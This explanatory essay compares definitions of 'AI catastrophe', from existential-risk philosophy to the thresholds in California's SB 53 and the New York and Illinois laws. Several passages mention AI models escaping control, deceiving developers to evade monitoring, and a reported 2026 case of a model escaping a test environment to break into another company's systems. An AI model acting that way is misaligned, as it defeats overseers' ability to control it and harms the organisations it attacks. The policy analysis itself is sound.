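# What counts as an AI catastrophe, and how it differs from severe social disruption

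## What the dispute is about

An AI catastrophe is very large harm that artificial intelligence causes or helps to cause. Lawmakers, AI companies, forecasters and philosophers all use the term, but they disagree about how much harm is required, whether mass unemployment or political upheaval can qualify, and whether an AI system has to do the harm itself. These disagreements are partly about words, but the definition can determine whether a company has to report an incident or how a forecast is scored.

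In one invented event, a small group tries to grow a dangerous pathogen and keeps failing until an AI chatbot helps it find its mistakes. The group releases the pathogen in a port city. Within four months 2,000 people die, and the country loses about $300 billion through business closures, medical costs and lost trade. In a second invented event, companies in a country of the same size hand the work of several million clerks, programmers and call-centre staff to AI systems over four years. Nobody breaks a law, and every AI system does what its buyer wants. Lost earnings, bad loans and emergency public support come to about $300 billion, and health researchers later attribute some 2,000 suicides and overdose deaths to the layoffs.

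Many people would probably call the first event an AI catastrophe and hesitate over the second. The totals are the same, so the size of the harm can't explain the hesitation. The kind of harm might explain it, since an infection kills directly, while a layoff takes away income and standing and kills only some people, later and through other causes. AI's role might matter too, though it can support the opposite judgment, because people did the killing in the first event after a chatbot removed one obstacle, while AI systems took over the work itself in the second. Someone who reserves the term for harm that AI does on its own would call the first event a terrorist attack and might not know what to call the second.

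The term "AI catastrophe" combines questions about how bad the harm is, what kind of harm it is, and what part AI played. The answers vary independently. If a malfunctioning AI-guided drone kills one bystander, AI is directly involved, but few people would call the death a catastrophe. Two people may also deny that an event was an AI catastrophe for different reasons, one because they think the death toll is too small and the other because they think humans were responsible.

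### Catastrophe and existential catastrophe

The dispute is over the word "catastrophe", which roughly means harm so large that people treat it as different in kind from ordinary accidents and losses. Any more exact definition favours one side of the dispute. *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), a primer from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), ranks crises by how well states can respond. Emergencies set off a local response and disasters a regional one. A catastrophe requires the highest levels of state response, and its effects are at first unmanageable or mismanaged, with large losses of life or economic vitality. *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a web page that Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published alongside a 2008 book of essays, instead requires serious damage on a global scale. Both invented events fail that test because they stayed within one country. Either might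 pass the CNAS test if it overwhelmed the government for a while. Other authors define catastrophe by a number of deaths or dollars, and their numbers differ widely.

"Existential catastrophe" has a firmer meaning, although CNAS complains that people use "catastrophic" and "existential" interchangeably. The most cited definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013), who in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* calls a risk existential if it threatens either "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or the "permanent and drastic destruction" of that life's potential to develop in desirable ways. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, judges this essentially equivalent to the philosopher Toby Ord's shorter definition, "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", because extinction would also destroy that potential.

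Extinction is only one way to meet these definitions. Bostrom classifies risks by scope, from one person up to nearly all future generations, and by severity, which can be imperceptible, endurable or crushing. Existential risks are those that are crushing and affect nearly all future generations. Humanity could survive and still suffer this kind of harm if it never came near the limits of its technological capability, reached them in an irremediably flawed way, or reached them in good shape and then ruined its prospects. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, sorts the outcomes more simply into extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia.

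An AI catastrophe differs from severe social disruption in whether humanity can recover, rather than in how many people die. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought that most people see the bigger difference between peace and the 99% war. He saw it between the two wars, because only the second ends all later human history. But Greaves points out that some theories in population ethics don't clearly imply that early extinction would be enormously bad, so a person who holds such a theory has less reason to treat extinction as a separate category.

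Permanence is awkward too. Greaves imagines a worldwide dictatorship that advanced technology makes almost impossible to remove, with about a 1% chance that somebody overthrows it. If "potential" means the best future that remains possible, the takeover destroys no potential, because the good future is still possible. Greaves thinks it should count all the same, and so prefers to work with expected value, the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probability. Let L(C) be the expected value that humanity's future loses through an event C, and L(X) the loss if humanity went extinct at once and painlessly. C is an existential catastrophe if

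L(C) > α × L(X)

where α is a large fraction. Greaves suggests 90% and says that 50% would also be reasonable. So even the strictest term in this vocabulary contains a cut-off that someone has to choose.

An AI catastrophe can be enormous without being existential. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts a catastrophe as non-existential, roughly, if people survive, enough of civilisation's capacity remains or can be recovered, and people keep or can regain meaningful control over their affairs. Showing that AI could cause extinction therefore takes much more than showing that it could cause severe disruption.

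### Severe social disruption

"Disruption" does not by itself imply harm. *Conceptual Disruption and the Ethics of Technology*, drawing on the philosopher Jeroen Hopster, uses "social disruption" for changes that prevent important aspects of society from continuing as before. Hopster's *What are socially disruptive technologies?* includes social relations, institutions and values among the things technologies can disrupt. *Defining socially disruptive technologies and reframing the ethical challenges they pose* (Anderson, Hopster and Lundgren, 2026) discusses birth control, which many people regard as a great gain, alongside deepfakes. Severe social disruption is a narrower idea. It means serious breakdown or upheaval in work, politics or essential services, with or without deaths.

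The layoffs in the second invented event clearly qualify as severe social disruption. It is harder to say whether such disruption differs from catastrophe in degree or in kind. If the difference is only one of degree, enough disruption adds up to a catastrophe, but if they differ in kind, no amount does until people start dying from it.

Some definitions of catastrophe explicitly include social disruption. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives two examples of catastrophic harm: deaths in the millions or "severe disruption to the social and political global order". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) illustrates catastrophic risk with mass unemployment that destabilises entire economies. By contrast, Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) lists a national recession among the "endurable" harms, which people either recover from or find ways to cope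 with. But that example concerns only one country, and a worldwide collapse of employment might not be endurable in the same sense.

Disaster officials don't separate catastrophe from social disruption. In its *Definition*, the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) describes a disaster as a "serious disruption of the functioning of a community or a society" that hazardous events cause and that leads to human, material, economic or environmental losses. Its notes add that the effects may exceed what a community or state can handle with its own resources. The Future of Humanity Institute also linked the two causally, observing that much of the damage from many kinds of destructive event comes through second-order effects on social order. The closed businesses and lost trade of the pathogen case are effects of that sort. A lawmaker may still have good reasons to exclude disruption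 from a definition of catastrophe, but it would be hard to argue that the two are unrelated.

### Accident, misuse and structure

Researchers have separate terms for the part AI plays in a harm. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) started with two categories already in common use, misuse and accidents. Misuse is the unethical use of an AI system, most clearly when someone intends to do harm with it. In an accident, the system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. They objected that both categories cover only the last step before the harm, the culprit or the malfunction. They added structural risk, which comes from the way a technology changes people's incentives and surroundings.

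Zwetsloot and Dafoe's historical example is the railways of 1914. According to a prominent but contested account, interlocking timetables forced European states to mobilise fast and completely or not at all, which contributed to a war even though the trains ran as intended. Their main AI example is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each state being able to retaliate after an attack. If AI made it much easier to track missiles and submarines, a state that feared for its own arsenal might escalate first in a crisis. Even if the fighting involved no AI system, Zwetsloot and Dafoe would still hold that AI had raised the risk of nuclear war.

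They also suggest identifying structural risk by imagining that one agent behaves differently. A more careful engineer or a thwarted criminal would make an accident or a misuse much less likely, but a structural risk would stay about the same. They compare structural risk to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set off the slide. The test separates the two invented events fairly well. Stopping the group would prevent the outbreak, but if one company were persuaded to keep its clerks, its competitors would still automate. Zwetsloot and Dafoe themselves mention labour displacement among the structural effects.

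Real events are harder to classify by cause. When an Uber self-driving car killed someone in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system, which would make the death a plain accident. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad next to its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive. An incident form with room for only one cause would have to omit either the disabled brake or the pressures that led engineers to disable it.

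"Accident" is also a very broad category. It covers the faulty car and, at least in principle, loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside the control of its developer or user. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) separates the two in its list of four sources of catastrophic risk: malicious use, competitive races, accidents in the organisations that build and run AI, and "rogue AIs" that people fail to control. The distinction matters because some people would reserve the term "AI catastrophe" for rogue AI.

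### Two ways to displace people

The claim that AI will displace people can mean that they lose work or income because AI does the work (economic displacement), or that they lose their say over decisions and institutions to AI systems or those who command them (disempowerment). Writers mix the two meanings. In a single paragraph about competitive races, Hendrycks and colleagues warn of both "mass unemployment" and "the displacement of humanity" by AI systems with advantages over humans.

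Job loss and political disempowerment can each happen without the other. A rich country could give its displaced clerks comfortable pensions and keep holding free elections. Everyone could also keep their jobs under a government that uses AI surveillance to make opposition impossible. The biggest difference is the prospect of repair. Voters who lose their jobs can still demand income support, retraining or a tax on the firms that gained, but people who lose their political power have no means of demanding anything. Disempowerment could therefore be an existential catastrophe of Ord's dystopian kind even without mass death, while job loss alone probably couldn't. Job loss might lead to disempowerment if people whose labour nobody needs also lose their bargaining power, but that causal claim needs its own evidence.

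### A survey that asked about both

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed people who work on natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language, and asked about disruption and catastrophe separately. The survey took place in May and June 2022, some months before the release of ChatGPT. Of the respondents who took a side, 73% agreed or weakly agreed that automation of labour through AI "could plausibly lead to economic restructuring and societal changes" this century at least as large as those of the Industrial Revolution. 36% agreed that AI systems might plausibly make decisions before 2100 that led to a catastrophe "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war".

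The two statements differ on all three questions at once, so the gap doesn't measure the share of researchers who expected upheaval but no catastrophe. The benchmark moves from the Industrial Revolution to nuclear war, and the subject moves from change, which a respondent might welcome, to harm. The first statement is also about automation in general, while the second requires decisions by the AI itself. A respondent who feared an AI-assisted pathogen could reasonably have disagreed with the second statement, because terrorists would be making the decisions. Michael and colleagues omit the requirement for AI decisions from their own summary, which refers to a major global catastrophe "caused by ML systems".

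Several respondents objected that "all-out nuclear war" was far too strong and said they would have agreed with something milder. Michael and colleagues infer from this that the 36% figure understates serious concern. Others objected that AI systems don't make decisions, because every such "decision" goes back to the people who chose the training data, the design and the use.

The figures are a rough record of opinion in one field in 2022. The analysis covers 327 researchers, about 5% of those eligible. Of these, 58% were American, compared with 35% of the members of the field's main professional association. Researchers who agreed that an outcome was plausible could also have thought it likely or very unlikely.

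### The order of the choices

Anyone defining an AI catastrophe must first decide what the definition is for, because a law that requires companies to report incidents needs a different definition from a forecasting question. The next choices are how severe the harm must be, what kinds of harm count, and over how long the harm may add up. These three depend only on what happened to the victims. The last two choices are about the AI, namely how much it must have contributed and whether people used it to do harm or it acted outside anyone's control. The pathogen release raises few difficulties until the question of how much the AI contributed. The layoffs raise difficulties earlier, over the kind of harm and the four years it took, so a definition may exclude them whatever the AI did.

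## Who uses a definition and what the current ones say

Lawmakers, AI companies, forecasters and officials who respond to incidents need a definition of AI catastrophe, but they need it at different times. A company has to know its legal duties before anything goes wrong, so a legal definition must depend on things the company can find out in advance. A company's safety framework has to trigger safeguards while a model is still in testing. A forecaster needs a question that somebody can later answer yes or no. An official may have only a few hours to decide whether to alert other governments.

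A definition can be too broad or too narrow, and the two errors aren't equally harmful to the people who use it. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes both errors for incident reporting. A narrow definition can leave out events that AI contributed to without being the immediate cause, while a broad one can overwhelm responders with events that need no coordinated action. For an official facing a possible pathogen release, the narrow error is usually worse, because a false alarm wastes some staff time but a missed outbreak can't be undone. This holds only while false alarms are rare enough that people still take alarms seriously.

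How widely a lawmaker should define a catastrophe depends on what the law does to the people it covers. If the law only makes companies publish documents and report incidents, a wide definition adds some paperwork. But a wide definition can stop harmless work if the law bans products or makes companies pay for all the damage, so the case for a narrow one is much stronger there. An AI company faces a similar trade-off over its safeguards, but it has a reason to prefer a definition that is too narrow, because the company bears the loss from an unnecessary delay, while mostly other people suffer if it releases a dangerous model.

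Forecasters can use a wide or a narrow definition as long as everyone reads it the same way. The nuclear-war benchmark in the 2022 survey of language researchers was good enough for collecting opinions, but it is too vague for a forecasting question, where people would probably disagree about how many deaths such a war would cause.

### Before the event and after it

A definition can apply to a danger or to an outcome. Greaves describes this as a choice between ex ante definitions, which depend on what people could expect at the time, and ex post definitions, which depend on what happened. Her own definition is ex ante, so the worldwide dictatorship in her example counts as an existential catastrophe from the day it takes power. Under an ex post definition, we would have to wait to see whether the dictatorship lasted, and if rebels eventually won, the takeover would not count as an existential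 catastrophe.

The choice matters just as much for smaller harms. Suppose the group with the pathogen gets all the help it needs from the chatbot, but its spraying device jams and nobody falls ill. The chatbot created a risk of catastrophe, judged ex ante, but there was no catastrophe when judged ex post. Rules about safeguards have to use the ex ante judgment, since safeguards are useless after the release, while rules about compensation need the ex post one. Incident reporting needs both, because officials want to hear about a jammed device as well as an outbreak. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, handles this by using two terms. Gomez and colleagues report that it calls an event that leads to actual harm an "AI incident" and an event that could plausibly lead to one an "AI hazard".

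### California's definition, clause by clause

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, also defines two terms, "catastrophic risk" for the period before an event and "critical safety incident" for the period after it. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, reproduces both definitions in full in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

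A catastrophic risk must be a "foreseeable and material risk" that comes from a developer's work on a frontier model, which means a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. If the chatbot in the pathogen case ran on a smaller model, the release would fall outside the definition no matter how much the chatbot had helped. The legislature acknowledges in its findings that models from smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, but leaves them to future legislation.

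There must be a risk that work on the model will "materially contribute" to the harm, so the model need not be the only cause. The harm must be either death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or property damage and losses above $1 billion. Serious injuries to 51 people would be enough, even if nobody died. Property can be intangible, but a separate section of the Act excludes any fall in the value of equity. If an AI system caused a panic that cut a company's market value by $5 billion, that loss would not count. The definition doesn't mention wages either, and the lost earnings of laid-off clerks would be hard to treat as lost property.

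All the harm must come from a single incident, in which the model does at least one of three things:

- it gives "expert-level assistance" to people who are making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- it acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and what it does is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
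- it evades the control of its developer or user.

This list covers human misuse unevenly. It includes people who use a model to build a biological weapon. But if criminals used a model to shut down a hospital network and supervised every step, the attack would not meet the cyberattack condition, even if hundreds of patients died. This is a little odd, because the legislature included AI-enabled hacking among the dangers in its findings.

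The Act then makes three exclusions. A risk does not count if it comes from information that is publicly accessible in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (the Act's term for a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model). This would matter a great deal in the pathogen case, where the developer could argue that the chatbot only repeated a laboratory manual. To pursue that argument, someone would have to compare the conversations with the published literature, which is slow work. The Act also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a frontier model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute. This last exclusion adds little, since the main definition already requires a material contribution.

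The pathogen release would probably qualify if it involved a frontier model whose advice was hard to find elsewhere. The layoffs would not qualify, however large the losses, because an AI system that processes invoices for a willing employer isn't doing any of the three listed things.

### What California counts as an incident

The term "critical safety incident" covers four kinds of event. The first is death or bodily injury that results from an outsider stealing or tampering with the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). The second is death or bodily injury that results from the developer losing control of the model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

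So the developer may have to report an event that nobody would call a catastrophe. A loss of control is reportable if it injures one person, and deception is reportable even if it harms no one. The part about a catastrophic risk that materialises is harder to interpret. Suppose that the model gave expert help with a pathogen that could easily have killed thousands, but the release killed three people. The risk could be said to have materialised when the pathogen escaped, which would make the three deaths reportable. It could also be read as a risk of more than 50 casualties, which never materialised. The Act doesn't specify which reading applies, and a law that copied the clause would have the same ambiguity.

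The same Act's whistleblower provisions contain a second version of both definitions. This version covers foundation models in general, without the computing threshold, and counts stolen weights as a critical safety incident even when they lead only to property damage. An employee could therefore encounter a "critical safety incident" under the whistleblower rules that the company has no duty to report.

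A larger gap appeared in summer 2026, when one of OpenAI's models escaped a controlled test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not cover the break-in, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, regards this as a mistake. The law's wording may explain why the break-in was not covered. A model that breaks into a company's computers has arguably evaded control, but if nobody is hurt and the damage stays far below $1 billion, the incident does not meet most of the law's alternative criteria for a reportable incident.

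The problem is more likely to be California's reporting rule, which relies so heavily on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risk, than its definition of catastrophe. Few people would call the break-in a catastrophe, and a definition broad enough to include it would make the word useless. OpenAI's proposed amendment would also leave the definition unchanged. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company asked in August 2026 for developers to be required to monitor models in training or evaluation for "potential serious incidents", meaning conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. Since SB 53 mainly imposes duties to publish and report, adding this category would be a fairly small burden.

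By January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the state's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The comment form on the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page lists the same three terms. "Catastrophic risk" is not among them, so the review could change which companies the law covers without anyone reconsidering that definition's figures of 50 people and $1 billion.

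### The copies in New York and Illinois

New York first enacted its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, then three months later replaced the text with one much closer to California's SB 53. The governor signed the new version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. The new version takes effect on January 1, 2027. The definition of catastrophic risk in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same casualty and property figures, three kinds of conduct and three exclusions as SB 53. New York also copied California's four kinds of critical safety incident and its rule on equity losses.

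Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Dougherty 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). The act again uses California's definition almost word for word. It adds enforcement by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine points out in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that neither of the other states requires this.

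Copying helps companies, which can assess one definition of risk instead of three, but it also means that the three states share the same gaps. A supervised cyberattack on a hospital, for example, falls outside the definition in California, New York and Illinois. The states' agreement is weak evidence that the definition is good, because they did not arrive at it independently.

Anyone applying these definitions should work from the statutes, because summaries often get the details wrong. The Wiley Rein alert applies a condition from the clause on deceptive models to the clause on evading control. Davis Wright Tremaine lists fraud among the crimes in the Illinois definition, but the text names only murder, assault, extortion and theft, including theft by false pretense. Even an analysis for a California State Assembly committee describes catastrophic risks as those causing more than 50 deaths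 or $1 billion in damage, which omits serious injuries. That shorthand would exclude an event with 10 deaths and 60 serious injuries, which meets the statutory threshold.

### When a company writes its own definition

SB 53 also legally requires large frontier developers to publish and follow their own "frontier AI framework". A frontier developer counts as large if its corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The framework must describe how the company decides whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it then applies, and how it reviews them before releasing the model or using it extensively in-house.

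Companies therefore need a different kind of threshold from the one in the statute, because nobody can count casualties while a model is still in testing. They have to translate a harm, such as 50 people dead or injured, into something a test can measure, such as how much the model helps a novice trying to grow a pathogen. This takes a lot of guesswork about who would misuse the model and what else they would need, so two companies could accept California's definition in full and still disagree about whether a particular model needs extra safeguards.

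According to the Assembly committee's analysis, California's bill sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A company may reserve the word "catastrophic" for much larger harms in its own documents, but it would still have to explain how it handles risks that meet California's lower threshold, because the Act defines a framework as a set of protocols for managing catastrophic risk as the statute defines it.

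The wording matters because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including assessments of loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). This is an outside group's accusation, and only the state's attorney general can bring a case. But it illustrates a weakness in making companies' own promises enforceable, because a company that promises detailed assessments of many dangers has more promises to break than one that promises few. A company can also revise its framework later if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

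### Who decides, and how quickly

The developer makes the first decision about whether an event is a critical safety incident. In all three states it must then notify a state office, within these limits:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| The clock starts when the developer | discovers the incident | determines that it happened, or learns enough for a reasonable belief that it did | learns enough for a reasonable belief that it happened |
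| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |

When a reporting deadline starts may matter as much as how many hours it allows. A California developer could argue that it hasn't discovered a critical safety incident until its investigation has confirmed one. That argument is harder to make under New York's codified rule, New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), because a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred is enough to start the deadline. Illinois uses the same test.

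The 24-hour report goes to the police or another suitable public authority, but the rule applies only to something that already counts as a critical safety incident. The developer might read its logs and find that the group in the port city has been getting expert help with its pathogen for weeks. If nobody has died, the weights are safe, and the model has neither escaped nor deceived anyone, then on a plain reading no critical safety incident has occurred and the 24-hour rule doesn't apply. The developer would very likely call the police anyway, but the Act wouldn't clearly require it to do so while a call could still prevent the outbreak.

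Members of the public can also report incidents to the governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which runs the scheme, through a portal linked from its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Cal OES reviews the reports, which are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 it will publish yearly summaries of anonymised, aggregated information. This secrecy protects trade secrets and security, but because of it outsiders may never learn how officials interpret an unclear phrase like the one about a risk that materialises.

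### When to alert other countries

In April 2026, Gomez and colleagues proposed criteria for deciding when an incident should become an international matter, which none of these state deadlines determines. They reviewed SB 53, the EU's AI Act, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and the incident rules of other industries, and narrowed 27 possible criteria to eight. A flowchart puts the criteria in order and leads to one of three outcomes: escalation, which mobilises an international response; an alert, which offers information or support; or no action.

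The responder first asks whether AI helped cause the incident and whether the incident is in scope. The responder then escalates some threats immediately, without waiting for a casualty count. These include expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, theft of the weights of a model that could greatly assist misuse, and a system that has evaded its developer's control. Two of these come almost directly from California's list of conduct, but without the requirement of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The pathogen group's conversations would qualify for escalation before the pathogen was released. For any other incident, the responder considers how severe the harm is, whether it could cross borders and whether it could be irreversible.

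Gomez and colleagues argue that waiting for confirmed harm is one of the main reasons current rules miss dangerous events. A developer can see that a model is helping someone build a weapon but not what happens afterwards, and the hospital treating the patients has no access to the conversations. This criticism applies to most of California's incident definition, though not to the clause on deceptive models. Gomez and colleagues also object to thresholds that are hard to test under time pressure, such as the EU's reference to infringements of obligations that protect fundamental rights. A lawyer might need weeks to decide whether one had occurred.

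The definition leaves out two familiar criteria, intent and a separate threshold for economic loss. It omits intent because responders can rarely establish it in the first hours, and because international health rules apply to an outbreak whether it is natural or deliberate. It omits the economic threshold because that would ignore harms that aren't financial. Both choices make sense for someone who has to act quickly, but they would make less sense in a law that assigns blame or sets compensation.

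When Gomez and colleagues applied the criteria to ten documented incidents, five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no action. In one of the five, people used the Grok image generator to mass-produce sexualised images, some of minors, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. The harm was serious and international, but it would not meet California's definition of catastrophic risk, so an incident can justify an international response without being a catastrophe in the legal sense. The test was small, and Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might have judged the incidents differently.

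An alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin was not carried out. Nobody had confirmed that AI was involved, and the accused already knew some toxicology. AI's role would also be hard to establish in the port city. In the first days, doctors would see patients with an unfamiliar infection, while the evidence that a chatbot had helped would still be in the developer's logs.

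## How much harm is enough

People who have put a number on how severe a catastrophe must be have chosen very different ones. Severity may still look like the easy part of a definition, since doctors in the port city could count the dead long before anyone read the chatbot's logs.

The three state laws, with their threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion, are at the low end. New York initially had a higher casualty figure. The bill its legislature passed in 2025 defined "critical harm" as 100 or more people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage, according to the law firm Hunton's summary, *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). The AI company Anthropic described greater harm in its 2023 safety policy, which gave "thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage" as an example of a catastrophe. Kasirzadeh quotes and criticises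 that definition in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (2024).

Researchers have set even higher thresholds. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate AI risks on a five-level scale. Its top level, "catastrophic", meant more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. Saeri and colleagues mention that forecasting tournaments have used a threshold of 800 million deaths, about a tenth of humanity.

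| Definition | People | Money | Implied dollars per casualty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | more than 50 dead or seriously injured | more than $1 billion | $20 million |
| New York's 2025 text | 100 or more dead or seriously injured | at least $1 billion | $10 million |
| Anthropic, 2023 | thousands dead | hundreds of billions of dollars | about $100 million |
| Saeri and colleagues | more than 1 million dead | more than $100 billion | $100,000 |
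| Forecasting tournaments | 800 million dead | no figure | none |

The last column divides each money threshold by the matching casualty threshold. Anthropic's ratio uses 2,000 deaths and $200 billion, roughly the smallest amounts that count as "thousands" of deaths and "hundreds of billions" of dollars.

The lowest casualty figure is 50 and the highest is 800 million, a difference of about seven orders of magnitude. The highest money figure is only about 200 times the lowest. Some of the spread exists because the definitions serve different purposes. Saeri and colleagues, for example, needed room for four milder levels below "catastrophic".

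Both invented events, with 2,000 deaths and $300 billion in losses, reach the figures in the first three rows. They reach Saeri and colleagues' threshold only on financial losses, because the scale requires 1 million deaths. Both fall far short of the tournaments' threshold.

### Dollars and deaths

The implied rates can be compared with the value of a statistical life, which US agencies use to decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost. The US Department of Transportation put this value at $13.2 million in 2023 prices. The figure reflects what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay $132 to lower that risk by 1 in 100,000, they would together pay $13.2 million to prevent one expected death.

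At that rate, 50 deaths are equivalent to $660 million, so the state laws require about one and a half times as much harm from a purely economic event as from a deadly one. The real gap is wider, because these laws count a serious injury the same as a death. New York's 2025 text comes closest to the official value, since its threshold of 100 deaths is equivalent to $1.3 billion. Anthropic's threshold of 2,000 deaths is equivalent to about $26 billion, and its economic threshold of $200 billion is more than seven times that.

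Saeri and colleagues' scale is skewed in the opposite direction, and by much more. A million deaths would be equivalent to $13.2 trillion, about 130 times their money threshold, so an expert who pictures a banking crisis can reach "catastrophic" at a far lower level of harm than one who pictures a pandemic. The dollar amount per casualty also varies between their lower levels. The upper limit of "substantial" harm is 99 casualties or $100 million, roughly $1 million per casualty, while the upper limit of "severe" harm is 1 million deaths or $10 billion, which is $10,000 per death.

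Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the entries at each level might not be equivalent. They suggest that a permanent slide into authoritarian rule, which their scale puts at the same level as 1 million deaths, might belong closer to 100 million. They also warn that experts may have concentrated on whichever harm was easiest to quantify. Anyone citing the study's probabilities of catastrophe should therefore ask which harm the experts had in mind, particularly for risks such as unemployment, where money is the obvious measure.

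Rates other than the official value are defensible, because that value is based on American incomes and attitudes to risk and wasn't designed for events that kill thousands of people at once. A lawmaker could also reasonably require a larger economic loss to match each death, because insurers and governments can replace money but not lives. That argument supports the high rates in the state laws and in Anthropic's policy, but not a rate of $100,000.

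The word "or" causes a separate problem, because it means deaths and property damage count separately. Suppose an AI-enabled attack kills 45 people and destroys $900 million of property. It falls short of both state thresholds, although the combined harm is about $1.5 billion at the official value of a life. A law could add the two kinds of harm together, but legislators would then have to put a dollar value on human life in the statute, and most would be reluctant to do that.

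### An outage and a hurricane

In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. Few people, if any, died because of it, but Parametrix, which insures against computer outages, estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft.

If an AI system had caused the same outage, the total cost would have been more than five times the states' $1 billion figure but under 3% of $200 billion. The outage would have fallen in the "severe" range on Saeri and colleagues' scale. I think most people remember it as an expensive nuisance, which suggests that $1 billion is a low threshold for an event that kills nobody. Weather disasters suggest the same, since the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration counted 27 in 2024 that each cost the country at least $1 billion.

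Hurricane Harvey, which flooded Houston in 2017, caused $125 billion in damage and directly killed at least 68 people, according to the US National Hurricane Center's 2018 report. That exceeds both state thresholds but falls short of both of Anthropic's. Saeri and colleagues' scale counts Harvey as catastrophic because of the financial damage, even though the scale's death threshold is about 15,000 times the storm's direct death toll.

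These definitions can't be placed in a single order from lenient to strict. Saeri and colleagues require about 500 times as many deaths as Anthropic did, yet their scale includes Hurricane Harvey, which Anthropic's figures leave out. Losses can also remain uncertain after the event. For Harvey, the National Hurricane Center gave a 90% confidence interval of $90 billion to $160 billion, so officials couldn't have been sure that the damage had passed $100 billion.

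### What counts as a loss

A money threshold also depends on which losses go into the total. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compare two figures for cybercrime. One is an estimate of worldwide damage of about $500 billion a year (range $100 billion to $1 trillion), which includes the cost of defending against attacks and responding to them but leaves out stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations. The other is the $16.6 billion in losses that victims reported to the FBI in 2024. Much of the gap arises because many crimes go unreported and the larger estimate covers the whole world, but some of it arises because that estimate counts security spending as harm. SB 53 probably wouldn't count that spending, because a company that buys security software hasn't lost any property.

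California's legislators changed both the casualty figure and the definition of loss while drafting SB 53. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) describes the July 2025 version, which set the threshold at more than 100 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in "damage to rights in money or property". By September the casualty figure had fallen to 50. The enacted text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), instead uses the phrase "damage to, or loss of, property".

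Under the enacted wording, money that an AI system steals from bank accounts is plainly lost property, and so is a warehouse that it burns down. Wages that a clerk has earned but not yet received are a debt, which might count as intangible property. Wages that the clerk would have earned next year are much harder to include, because most employees have no right to keep their jobs, so the clerk hasn't lost anything they already owned. Lost output raises the same difficulty. If an attack stops a food factory for a week, the meat that spoils in its freezers is lost property, but the sausages it would have made probably aren't.

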